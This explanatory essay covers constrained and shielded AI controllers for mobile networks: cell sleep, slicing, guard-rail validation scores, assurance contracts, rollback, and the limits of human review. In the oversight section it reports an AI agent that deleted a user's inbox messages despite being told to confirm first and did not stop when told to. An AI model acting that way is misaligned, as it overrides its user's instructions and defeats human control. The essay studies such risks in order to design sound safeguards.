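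Some controllers use a limit that is stricter than an average but looser than a ban. *Kairos* (2025), which puts radio units to sleep, applies its penalty to a high quantile of the predicted delay, so that even unusually bad outcomes should stay within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (2026) keeps time-averaged limits but adds an explicit memory of past violations, so the controller can take into account how much of its allowance it has already used.

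The ban is easier to defend for emergency calls. Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, describes an energy-saving application that switches off a cell with no traffic, even though it is the only cell in the area serving the emergency slice. His proposed remedy includes a rule that software must never switch off the last cell serving such a slice.

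In the table, the ban and the penalty of 4,000 kWh have the same effect, but larger energy savings could change that. If a new type of radio saved 9 kWh a night, the penalty would still subtract only 8, and the controller would switch off all four cells. The ban is a hard constraint, so it would still prevent this. Over a year, the network uses 2,190 kWh more under the ban than under the average limit, or 6 kWh a night, and the ban prevents an expected 0.73 failed calls. The ban doesn't apply where a neighbouring cell actually covers the same ground, so the cell can sleep.

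### OnSlicing and violations during learning

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and on a live network the errors affect customers. Liu, Choi and Han (2021) measured this effect in *OnSlicing*, using a small testbed with 4G and 5G radios, switches, a core network and edge servers. The testbed ran three slices, for augmented reality, video and remote control of devices. Smartphones generated traffic following patterns recorded at base stations in the Italian province of Trento. A separate agent for each slice adjusted its resources 96 times per simulated day. A slice violated its service agreement if its average cost over the day exceeded 5%.

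An agent with a fixed penalty violated the agreements more than 30% of the time while learning. A rule-based controller had no violations, but it used far more resources. OnSlicing combines the Lagrangian method with two precautions. Its agents first learn to imitate the rule-based controller. During the day, they forecast the total cost, and if the forecast exceeds the limit, the rule-based controller takes over until midnight.

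| Version, during learning | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full OnSlicing | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Takes over only after the limit is broken | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Rule-based controller never takes over | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Full OnSlicing with large errors added to its forecasts | 52.91% | 1.03% |

The takeover accounts for most of the last drop in violations, from 2.94% to 0.06%. The Lagrangian penalty helps the agent learn a good policy eventually, but it can't stop the agent from taking bad actions in the meantime. After training, OnSlicing used 20.19% of the resources with no violations, while the rule-based controller used 52.18%. OnRL, an earlier method of learning on a live system, had 15.40% violations even after Liu and colleagues adapted it to account for the limits.

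The approach depends on having a safe rule to fall back on. When the decision is whether to put a cell to sleep, the obvious rule is to leave it on. The zero result still allows a slice to miss its target at some point in the day, as long as its daily average stays below 5%.

An operator can also avoid experiments on customers by training on old data. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for antenna angles, using records from a controller that engineers already consider safe, and aims to guarantee that the new policy improves on the old one. Other researchers build the constraint into training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, cites a slicing system by Zangooei and colleagues that had fewer violations during training as a result. The remaining violations may be acceptable for video but hardly for emergency calls.

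### Ericsson's shield for antenna tilt

Ericsson researchers tested a shield on another radio problem. Tilting an antenna downwards gives nearby phones a stronger signal and reduces interference with other cells, but too much tilt leaves people at the edge without coverage. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, build their shield as follows:

1. An engineer writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".
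2. A learning agent practises in a simulator, which records each state, action and next state.
3. Software groups the states into coarse categories and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one category to another.
4. A model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, finds the sequences that break the rule.
5. The shield blocks any action with at least a 10% chance of starting such a sequence.

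The test used a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users. For a rule about signal, coverage and quality, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it. The reported number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The agent's total reward rose by 68.5%, so safety and performance didn't conflict in this case.

With the shield on, almost a fifth of the states were still unsafe. One reason is the 10% threshold, which Nikou and colleagues say an operator could lower. For the sleeping cell, the chance of a failed call is about 0.2% a night, so a shield that applied the 10% threshold to failed calls would let the cell sleep every time. The rule has to be about coverage, which the software can predict with near certainty if its map is right.

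The paper also shows, apparently unintentionally, how hard it is to translate a rule into formal logic. It explains one formula as meaning that the antenna never overshoots, or sends its signal too far into other cells' areas. But the printed formula uses "eventually" where it should use "always", so an antenna that overshoots repeatedly would still satisfy it by stopping once. An operator that puts an ethical rule into formal logic needs somebody to check the formula against the original rule.

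### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) compared a penalty, a Lagrangian method and a kind of shield in one simulation. The controllers divided a base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming, using recorded gaming traffic. The shield predicts the delay a proposed division would cause. If that delay is over the limit, the shield substitutes the nearest division that should meet it. The tests covered familiar and unfamiliar traffic, with the original 10-millisecond limit on gaming delays and a stricter limit of 5 milliseconds.

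The penalty-based controller failed to meet the long-term limit in each of the four kinds of test, and the Lagrangian controller kept violations low only in familiar conditions. SafeSlice reduced violations at individual decisions by up to 93.24% compared with the other methods, which left about one in fifteen even in the best comparison. It used more capacity than the penalty-based controller and slightly less than the Lagrangian one.

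SafeSlice's weak point is its delay model, whose typical error was 4.42 on a scale of 0 to 50 (presumably milliseconds), nearly as large as the stricter limit. Nagib and colleagues suggest this error may be why SafeSlice did worse when they tightened the limit.

Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, applies a constrained Markov decision process to cell sleep. Every second, the controller chooses between active, light sleep and deep sleep for each of seven simulated cells. It has limits on average delay, throughput and violations of the service agreement, and a small penalty for each change of mode discourages frequent switching. Training mixes ordinary traffic with sudden surges. Compared with leaving every cell on, the controller saved 41.4% of the energy in ordinary traffic, 10.5% under stress and 22.9% under a type of stress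 not included in training.

Kumar reports no violations in either stress test. This is encouraging for delay and speed, but the tests don't measure lost coverage. A simulated cell keeps 35% of its capacity even in deep sleep, so the model never includes a case where someone in a basement loses their only connection.

Violation rates from these experiments aren't comparable because OnSlicing counts bad days, SafeSlice counts decisions followed by long delays, and Ericsson's figures refer to states of a simulated antenna. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, asks researchers to report how they define a violation and to record both the action the controller proposed and the one the network carried out. Without that record, readers can't tell a shield that rarely acts from one that constantly corrects a bad controller.

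### Harms the network cannot measure

A learning controller needs examples, and failed emergency calls are too rare to provide enough of them. If the cell in the example stayed off every night for a year, there would be a 48% chance of no failures, in which case the controller would learn that switching the cell off is harmless. When a call fails, it may also be missing from the measurements, as with the phone in the basement.

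The operator therefore has to limit something it can measure instead, such as the estimated area with a usable signal. That estimate comes largely from phones that have a connection, so it is least reliable in the places where the limit matters most. The operator would also have to estimate the 0.002 in the example from coverage maps, population and past call rates. If the true number were 0.004, the 25% policy would cause twice as many failures as the limit allows while appearing to meet it.

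Limits can also fail on quantities that the network does measure, because conditions change. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) evaluated adjustable service limits on 70 cells over one week. Cells spent less time switched off under stricter limits, but the strategy still broke its limits on outages, although without severe errors. The paper concludes that the model needs retraining.

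### When limits conflict

An operator may write several reasonable limits that the network can't satisfy together. In Ericsson's system, the model checker may find that every sequence of actions breaks the rule. When this happened, the researchers rewrote the rule by trial and error until some safe sequence existed. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a live network an engineer would be weakening a safety rule because the software couldn't satisfy it.

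Lexical ordering settles such conflicts in advance by having the operator rank its goals. The software first finds the lowest possible V₁, the shortfall on the first goal. It then minimises V₂, the shortfall on the second goal, among the actions that keep V₁ at that level, and continues down the list.

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to settle disputes between xApps. These applications, some of which run on language models, can request targets but can't control the radio directly. Physical limits and the operator's rules, such as a minimum speed for protected users, always apply. Within these limits, the software ranks the targets and gives up the lowest-ranked ones first. It calculates each action by explicit optimisation rather than a learned policy. According to *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues,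 2026), such controllers can be easier to audit for some tasks.

In a simulation with four cells and 20 users, Xia and colleagues corrupted the applications' requests to varying degrees. Their system never let protected users' speeds fall below the minimum. Carrying out the requests directly violated that minimum in 30% to 86% of decisions, and trimming them to fit the physical limits violated it in 65% to 92%. They repeated the test over the air, with one indoor cell and four devices. Counting only physically possible actions, the system again had no violations, compared with up to 24.7% for direct execution and 9.4% for trimming.

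This protection reduces service for users lower in the ranking. When Xia and colleagues raised the target for ordinary users to 24 Mb/s, those users fell 21.7 Mb/s short, while protected users got almost all of their 3 Mb/s. Most of that shortfall came from limited capacity, since ranking all targets equally gave ordinary users at most 0.7 Mb/s more and left protected users about 0.1 Mb/s short.

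The ordering can harm lower-ranked goals much more if the top goal has no level at which it counts as met. Suppose an operator ranks minimising failed emergency calls above saving energy. Almost every cell improves someone's signal a little, so the software would keep all of them on, even if switching one off added only one failed call in a million years. An operator can avoid this by ranking targets, as xTRUCE does. The software then moves on to the next goal once the first target is met, so the ethical decision lies in choosing that target.

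Working through a ranked list also takes time. In the over-the-air test, 10.7% of the calculations missed the 0.1-second deadline. In those cases, the system used a simpler action that respected the fixed limits but didn't necessarily serve the ranked targets as well.

The guarantee holds only if some safe action exists, and the simulations left out networks in which the protected users' minimum speeds were physically unreachable. A storm could create that situation. Suppose a generator can power only one of two transmitters, each providing the last emergency coverage for a different valley. The ban forbids switching off either, and a ranking that puts emergency coverage first doesn't help, because both valleys have the same claim. Somebody has to decide which valley keeps its signal, or whether they take turns.

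## Checking a decision before the network carries it out

An operator may not know whether a controller will always stay within its built-in limits, so a runtime check tests each proposed action just before the network carries it out. The same check can cover applications from different vendors, including ones whose inner workings the operator can't inspect.

When an energy-saving application decides to switch off a cell, a management system turns that decision into a configuration command, and the radio carries it out. Sharma points out that no telecom standard puts a check between the decision and the command. Standards from 3GPP, the body that specifies mobile networks, let operators test a model in an emulated environment before deployment. Once the model is running, the only control these standards provide is a switch that turns the whole model off, so an operator can't block one bad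 decision and let the rest through.

Testing before deployment covers only the situations engineers thought to include, and they may not have included a night when cell B is out of service for repairs. Monitoring afterwards can detect an overloaded neighbour and wake cell A, but by then someone may have tried and failed to call an ambulance. A runtime check uses the state of the network at the moment of the decision. Ericsson's shield for antenna tilt does this for a single controller. Sharma designed the Guard Rail Validation framework for many agents working on the same network, and it checks riskier actions more closely.

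### How Guard Rail Validation scores an action

The framework rates every proposed action on six dimensions and multiplies each rating by a weight.

| Dimension | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1, one piece of equipment | 4, the whole network | 1 | 4 |
| Type of action | 0, reading data | 4, shutting down | 1 | 4 |
| Service affected | 1, sensors and meters | 4, emergency | 1.5 | 6 |
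| Agent's autonomy | 0, only advises | 2, acts alone | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0, immediate | 2, irreversible | 1 | 2 |
| Pattern over time | 0, normal | 2, back-and-forth changes or a burst from several agents | 1.5 | 3 |

The total is:

S = scope + action + 1.5 × service + autonomy + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern

Its maximum is 21. The management system itself looks up the type of action, so a compromised agent can't pass off a shutdown as a harmless read. Actions that only read data always count as low-risk.

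The total determines what happens next:

| Score | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Carry out the action and log it |
| 5–8 | Medium | Compare it with the operator's limits, such as a range for transmit power or a minimum number of cells per area |
| 9–12 | High | Ask one independent validator |
| 13 or more | Critical | Ask several validators, normally three; two must agree, or all of them if the action affects an emergency slice |

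A validator is a separate model or rule-based program that evaluates a proposed action using its own information. Its result is agree, disagree or uncertain. At the high level, disagreement blocks the action. An uncertain result triggers a response the operator has chosen in advance, which may be to delay the action, carry out a smaller version of it or escalate the decision.

The system then compares the approved action with others that are waiting. Suppose the energy-saving application requests that cell A be off while a fault-recovery application requests that it be on. The framework ranks the requests by the importance of the slice, then by urgency, the agents' past reliability, the operator's own rules and, finally, order of arrival. Both requests concern the same cell, so they rank equally on slice importance, and fault recovery takes priority because it is more urgent. The system delays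 or blocks the lower-ranked request, or passes it to a person.

This catches only direct conflicts, and Sharma leaves indirect ones to future work. If two applications each ask to switch off one of two overlapping cells, each request looks safe because the other cell is still on. A rule protecting the last emergency cell could miss this case too, unless the system treated pending requests as already carried out.

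The faster loops where xApps run leave no time to consult validators. Instead, the framework compares the xApps' actions with locally stored limits, passes anything outside those limits to the slower controller, and looks for suspicious patterns only afterward. Sharma acknowledges that this version is less safe than the full procedure.

### Scoring the only emergency cell

Sharma's example, in which an application switches off the only cell serving the emergency slice, scores as follows:

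| Dimension | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One cell | 1 |
| Type of action | Deactivation | 3 |
| Service affected | Emergency, 4 × 1.5 | 6 |
| Agent's autonomy | Acts alone | 2 |
| Reversibility | Immediate or delayed | 0 or 1 |
| Pattern over time | Normal | 0 |
| **Total** | | **12 or 13** |

In his walkthrough, Sharma rates reversibility as delayed. He writes that the total exceeds the critical threshold, but his ratings add up to exactly 13, the lowest critical score. Three validators then vote. One approves the switch-off because the cell has no load. The other two reject it, one because the area has no other emergency coverage and the other because it would break a coverage agreement. An emergency slice needs a unanimous vote, so the system blocks the action and notifies the operator.

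If the cell could come back on immediately, the total would be 12 and a single validator would decide. If that were the one that looked only at the load, the cell would shut down.

A small change to the weights has the same effect. If the affected service has a weight of 1.4 instead of 1.5, the walkthrough's total falls to 12.6, below the critical threshold. In a network without slices, the framework treats every service as ordinary broadband, so the action scores 10, even though people in a village with only one mast need it just as much in an emergency.

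The reversibility rating applies to the command, which an engineer can undo by switching the cell back on, but nobody can undo a failed emergency call. An operator that rated the possible harm instead would give 2 points for reversibility, bringing the total to 14.

None of the six dimensions measures whether another cell covers the same area. If cell A in the business district carries the emergency slice, switching it off also scores 13, even with cell B next to it. The validators therefore have to distinguish the dangerous case from the routine one, because both get the same score.

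### Why a separate ban would work better for this case

In a weighted sum, a low rating on one dimension can offset a severe one on another. Switching on a power-saving feature for ordinary broadband across the whole network could score 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 12, the same as cutting off the only emergency cell when the cell can come back immediately. It may be reasonable to give the two actions similar attention, but only the second is one the operator would never want.

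The framework uses the score only to set how closely it examines an action. Any change to equipment serving an emergency slice scores at least 8, so the framework always checks it against the operator's limits. The operator can also raise the weight for emergency services, but every routine change on those cells would then get more scrutiny.

A ban would come before the score and block any action that left an area without emergency coverage. Sharma suggests the rule about the last emergency cell as a possible validator and mentions a minimum number of cells as one of the medium level's limits. These rules could form the basis of a ban, but a validator has a guaranteed veto only when the vote must be unanimous, and the system might consult a different validator at the high level. The high level, as described, also doesn't require an action to pass the medium level's limits, so an action rated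 as high risk could avoid the rule on minimum cells.

The ban would still depend on an accurate coverage map. The operator would also still need a way to decide how much scrutiny to give everything the ban allows, and the score is better suited to that.

### How much the validators add

Voting rules trade missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose each validator wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. (These rates are invented.)

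| Rule | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One validator decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring unanimity is very good at stopping dangerous actions, but it also blocks safe ones. If 10,000 cells with an emergency slice could safely sleep each night, it would keep about 1,400 of them from sleeping, and the operator would get a notification for each.

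The validators are also unlikely to be fully independent. Sharma requires them to differ in at least one of model architecture, training data or validation method, but they could still all rely on the same coverage map. If every mistake came from that map, three validators would let through as many dangerous actions as one.

The rules for missing validators also need work. One passage requires the system to escalate any action rated high or critical that lacks the validators' agreement. Another allows an action rated high to be checked against the operator's limits instead if no sufficiently different validator is available, and the action passes that check if nobody has set a limit for the relevant parameter.

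Sharma argues for the framework by mapping its features to known attacks on network AI and to articles of the EU AI Act, and by working through the emergency-cell example. He reports no live trial and no measurements of delay or false alarms, and he acknowledges these gaps. He also warns that small changes in weights can move an action to another level. He recommends running the framework in a logging-only mode first, so that operators can see what it would have blocked before they let it block anything.

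### The assurance contract

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, combine a risk score with fixed limits. In their proposed gate, an action goes ahead only if it complies with policy, keeps certain properties of the network intact and has a risk below a threshold. They calculate the risk as:

Risk = α × impact + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

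Test coverage here means how well the available tests exercise whatever the action changes. This is another weighted sum, but it can only add a reason to refuse the action. If one of the properties is that every home keeps emergency coverage, switching off the last cell that serves a home fails even if the action's risk score is low.

The gate is one part of what they call an assurance contract, which ties each grant of authority to five conditions. An operator might write the contract for its energy-saving application like this:

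- **Tools:** the application may read load data and coverage maps, and may put listed cells to sleep or wake them. It has no other commands.
- **Evidence:** before each action, it must have a current load forecast and a coverage map less than a day old.
- **Gates:** cell B must stay below its 50% ceiling, and no area may lose emergency coverage.
- **Rollout, rollback and audit:** new settings start on a few cells, a fault wakes them again, and the system logs every step.
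- **Budget:** the application may put at most 200 cells to sleep each night.

The budget matters because individually acceptable actions can have an unacceptable combined effect. A limit of 200 cells would have reduced the average number of homes cut off each night by the energy-saving policy from 500 to ten.

The contract is a template, and Bilal and colleagues don't claim that anyone has implemented it in full. They reviewed 185 sources, in a search that ended in August 2026, and found 13 working systems in which a language model helped run networks or IT services.

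| What the system may do | Systems found | Evaluated in production or on an operational case |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnose problems with tools | 7 | 5, plus an early live prototype |
| Propose changes or make limited ones | 5 | 1 |
| Run a closed loop with broad authority | 0 | 0 |

There is less evidence for systems that have more power to act. None of the 13 studies tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it and undoing it, and none had an independently assessed rollback. The numbers are too small to describe the whole industry, and companies may run systems they haven't published. The count covers only language models, so it leaves out controllers such as OnSlicing.

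### Trial runs in a digital twin

An operator can gather evidence for a decision by trying the change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (Aroua, Aravanis et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses an energy-saving application and a twin tests its settings. A simple simulator that replays recorded traffic compares a batch of settings in seconds to minutes. A fuller twin, which runs the network software itself, takes a few minutes per scenario. That's fast enough for planning which cells will sleep overnight but far too slow for xApps.

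The evaluation replayed a month of operational data for a site with five carriers, or blocks of radio frequencies, and the forecasting application did not control a live network. One carrier always stayed on to guarantee coverage, so switching it off was in effect banned rather than left to the optimisation. With the application's best reported settings, the site used 19.61% less energy, and throughput was satisfactory 95.82% of the time.

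Aroua and colleagues also tested whether language models could turn 50 operator requests into the correct series of steps. This could include deciding whether a trial in the twin was mandatory. Large cloud models were right 85–95% of the time, and models with about eight billion parameters were right 40–55% of the time. An operator would be wise to enforce the trial in ordinary software, so that it still runs if the model makes a mistake.

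A digital twin can show how an energy-saving measure would affect customers before the network adopts it. In *ONDT* (2026), an application that switched extra-capacity cells on and off in a simulated network cut energy use by about 35%, but the share of cases with inadequate data speeds rose by 3–4 percentage points. An operator could decide from those figures that the saving wasn't worth it.

*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) also describes a trade-off between realism and scale. Mathematical models can cover a large network but ignore traffic. Emulation comes closer to real equipment but needs much more computing power, and a physical replica is the most faithful but covers the least. The paper's system, from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, uses language-model agents to plan and run tests on configuration changes, and a person approves the result. It found every error in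 a set of invented changes and reconstructed past incidents, taking six to seven minutes. This is promising for known kinds of faults, but we can't tell from it how many unfamiliar ones the system would miss.

A digital twin becomes unreliable when it drifts out of step with the real network. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) lets the control loop continue without the twin if the twin fails or drifts too far. This keeps the network responsive, but it removes a safeguard just when something has gone wrong. If the decision is whether to put a cell to sleep, it would be safer to stop and leave the cell on. Even a perfectly synchronised twin may omit a phone that the network's measurements missed, such as one in a basement.

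### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

After a successful trial, an operator can introduce a change in stages. It might apply new sleep settings to 100 cells, compare those cells with similar ones for a few nights, and extend the settings only if the results are good. Engineers call the initial group a canary.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a plan increases cell B's power so that it can cover cell A's area, then puts cell A to sleep. The final arrangement covers everyone, but if cell A goes to sleep before cell B's power rises, some phones lose service until it does. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the network to keep its essential properties throughout the rollout as well as at the end.

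Canaries are poor at revealing rare harms. If each sleeping cell causes an average of 0.002 failed emergency calls a night, a canary of 100 cells has an 82% chance of causing none on the first night. The operator might then extend the settings to 10,000 cells, which would cause about 20 failed calls a night. The canary would be more useful if the operator monitored a more common event, such as phones disappearing from the network when a cell goes to sleep and returning when it wakes.

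Automatic rollback restores the earlier settings when a measurement crosses a threshold. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system at Microsoft's Azure cloud service that repairs network faults in these steps:

1. It estimates which services and customers a repair could affect, checks that other equipment can take over, and looks for other work in progress that could make the effect worse.
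2. If the possible impact is too large, it blocks the repair and escalates it to an engineer.
3. Otherwise, it saves the current configuration and makes the change.
4. It tests the result and keeps watching for a set period.
5. If a test fails or the network's condition worsens, it restores the saved configuration.

The system also loses authority over a type of fault if its repairs fail too often. Malik reports that it resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention and takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and that none of those actions had an effect customers could see. These figures come from production use, which most of the proposals above lack. But they also come from the company running the system, without an independent assessment or a count of incidents, so readers can't tell how many unnecessary actions the 5% represents.

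Malik reports only that rollbacks were a small percentage of attempts, which doesn't show whether they happened at the right times. Bilal and colleagues give a made-up example with 20 harmful and 20 harmless changes, in which the system reverses 18 of the harmful changes and two of the harmless ones. It catches 90% of the harmful changes and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, but its overall rollback rate of 50% is a poor guide to either figure. In ordinary operation, harmful changes are much rarer. If they made up 1% of 1,000 changes, the same system would reverse nine harmful changes and 99 harmless ones, so about 92% of its rollbacks would be false alarms. That may be acceptable for sleeping cells, since a false alarm wastes only a little electricity.

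Cloud networks also have spare equipment, which a village with one mast lacks. Malik's system checks that other equipment can take over before it acts on a device, and in the village that check would fail every time. Each request would then go to an engineer, who may have only a few minutes to decide whether the software is right.

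## What human oversight can mean when a network acts faster than people

Most network decisions allow far less time than the few minutes an engineer might have to judge a repair. A base station allocates its airtime about a thousand times a second, and each decision is out of date before anyone could read it. What a person can contribute depends on how fast the control loop runs and how quickly a mistake can hurt someone.

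### Three forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Under policy-level oversight, people set the goals, limits and conditions for escalation but don't review individual actions.

*The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues) describes similar categories in the European Commission's ethics guidelines. In the loosest, "human-in-command", people decide only when and how to use a system. Policy-level oversight is slightly stronger, because people also choose which actions the system must refer to them.

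| Time per cycle | Example | Form of oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 milliseconds | A base station divides its airtime | Policy-level |
| 10 milliseconds to a second | An xApp steers phones between cells | Policy-level, though a person can switch off the whole application |
| Seconds to minutes | An rApp moves traffic away from a busy cell | Human on the loop |
| 15 minutes to hours | An energy-saving application puts cells to sleep | Human on the loop, with approval in advance for exceptional cells |
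| Days | Staff change the sleep settings or the fairness rule | Human in the loop |

The same network can use all three. A manager might approve a new value of α, which the base stations then apply millions of times without further human approval.

Monitoring only helps if people can respond before the harm is done. Suppose the energy-saving application reports every 15 minutes, and an engineer needs five minutes to understand a report and one minute to wake a cell. Someone could be without service for 21 minutes. That's tolerable if they're waiting for a video to load, but not if they're calling for help with a heart attack, so the application should either be barred from removing the last emergency coverage or need approval beforehand.

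The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile runs one of the slower loops, an energy-saving system, on its live network. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company, describe it in *6G* using a TM Forum assessment. The software collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand, decides what to do with each cell and makes the change itself. On 5G, it can take a cell out of service. If performance drops too far, it undoes the change, and repeated failures produce a ticket for staff. TM Forum scored part of the energy-saving work 4.0 after checking the assessment method and the evidence, but it did not check the network's actual performance.

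### How many reviewers a network would need

If a network makes N decisions a day, escalates a fraction f of them and each review takes t minutes, the number of eight-hour shifts needed per day is:

shifts = N × f × t / 480

Soldani and colleagues use a million configuration decisions a day as an illustrative assumption, which is not a measurement of any network. With five minutes for each review, the formula gives:

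| Share escalated | Reviews per day | Hours of work | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 10,417 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 | 104 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 | 10.4 |
| 0.03% | 300 | 25 | 3.1 |

The operator needs about 17 engineers to fill ten shifts a day, assuming each works 220 days a year and nobody takes a break.

The average also holds only if problems arrive evenly. If a storm produces 200 of the day's 1,000 escalations within an hour, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours of work, and the three or four engineers on duty would need nearly five hours to finish. Many of the actions awaiting review would be pointless or harmful by then.

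An operator could cut the ten shifts to about one by allowing 30 seconds per review. In 30 seconds an engineer can read a command but probably can't check a coverage map. Even at five minutes each, the work is monotonous. If one escalation in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who handles 96 in a shift will see about one harmful action.

### What a reviewer needs

A person who approves a network's actions has real control only if they have enough information, competence, time and authority, and a working means to intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an operator needs to meet these conditions whether or not the law applies.

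Information is often the weakest of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that work on people's files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. A network engineer faces the same difficulty if the screen shows "lock cell 4471" but not that 40 homes have no other signal. In Rakuten's loop, a 5G cell that is out of service may provide no performance data, so the software and anyone supervising it have to rely on measurements from the 4G network underneath.

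Reviewers need competence and time to avoid what Albrecht and colleagues call rubber stamping, which means accepting a decision without being able to assess it. They compare it to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Their account also shows why formal authority isn't enough, since a reviewer may approve quickly for fear of slowing the system down. An engineer who can refuse a switch-off but must explain every refusal to the manager responsible for the electricity budget will probably refuse less often than she should.

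Human controls have to work even if the agent misbehaves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. For this reason, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, put the checkpoint outside the agent. In their design, execution pauses at a point in the application until a person responds, and separate software enforces the pause. Engineers also need access that keeps working during an outage, which can otherwise lock them out of the tools they need to fix it.

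### Meaningful human control

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions can only cover the actions that reach her. The idea of meaningful human control covers the rest of the system as well. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it describes how people can remain responsible for a machine that they aren't operating directly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven:

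- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and intentions.
- Tracing: at least one person can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

One way to test tracking is to change something that people would consider a reason to act differently, then see whether the system's behaviour changes. For the loop that switches off cell A at night, the results are mixed:

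| What changes | What the loop does | Does it track the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A late train fills the street with people | Cell B's load rises and cell A comes back on | Yes |
| Cell B slows down after a fault, at the same load | Nothing, unless speed is also a condition for waking cell A | Only if an engineer included it |
| A phone in a basement loses its only signal | Nothing, because the phone has left the measurements | No |
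| A night clinic opens where only cell A reaches | Nothing, until someone updates the coverage map | No |

A ban on removing the last emergency coverage would improve the last two answers, provided the map was right.

Tracing, by contrast, is difficult because different people hold the relevant knowledge and power. The engineer on duty can wake cell A but doesn't know that a phone has disappeared. The manager who set the 50% ceiling on cell B can change it, but may not know that the map leaves out basements. The supplier's developer may know that the forecast ignores silent phones, but has no authority over the operator's network. Before the manager approves the policy and accepts responsibility for it, the operator could have the developer show her what the software can't detect.

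A network can also meet one condition without meeting the other. If the engineer signs a list of 200 cell numbers each evening, the operator can name a responsible person, but her signature doesn't make the software respond to the phone in the basement. A well-designed ban might protect every home for years after the only person who understood it has left the company.

Calvert places the people involved on a scale from distant to close. A regulator that requires emergency coverage influences why the system follows a strategy, while an engineer who adjusts a cell influences how it carries the strategy out. On this view, meaningful control can be shared among several people and doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Albrecht and colleagues reject the looser versions of this view, arguing that a person must be close enough to individual decisions to be genuinely responsible for the resulting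 harm. They conclude that human-in-command oversight is incompatible with meaningful control.

### How well people supervise automated systems

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a basic problem with supervision. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, such as noticing failures and taking over. People are poor at watching for rare events, and someone who seldom runs the system by hand loses the skill to do so. Bainbridge was writing about industrial control and didn't test her argument in an experiment, but it fits the night-time loop quite well. After 300 uneventful nights, the engineer who has to intervene may not have chosen which cells to put to sleep for almost a year.

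Experts can also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight, even against their better judgement. Albrecht and colleagues note that this bias operates subconsciously. Training can give a reviewer the expertise to avoid rubber stamping, but it's less likely to remove a bias she doesn't notice.

Recent measurements come mostly from software development, where AI agents ask people for permission to run commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test of these requests with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

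Testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

These findings are striking, but Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer who may have to explain an outage. Still, the fall during a session is worrying for a control room, where a reviewer might pass 50 prompts halfway through a shift.

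*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

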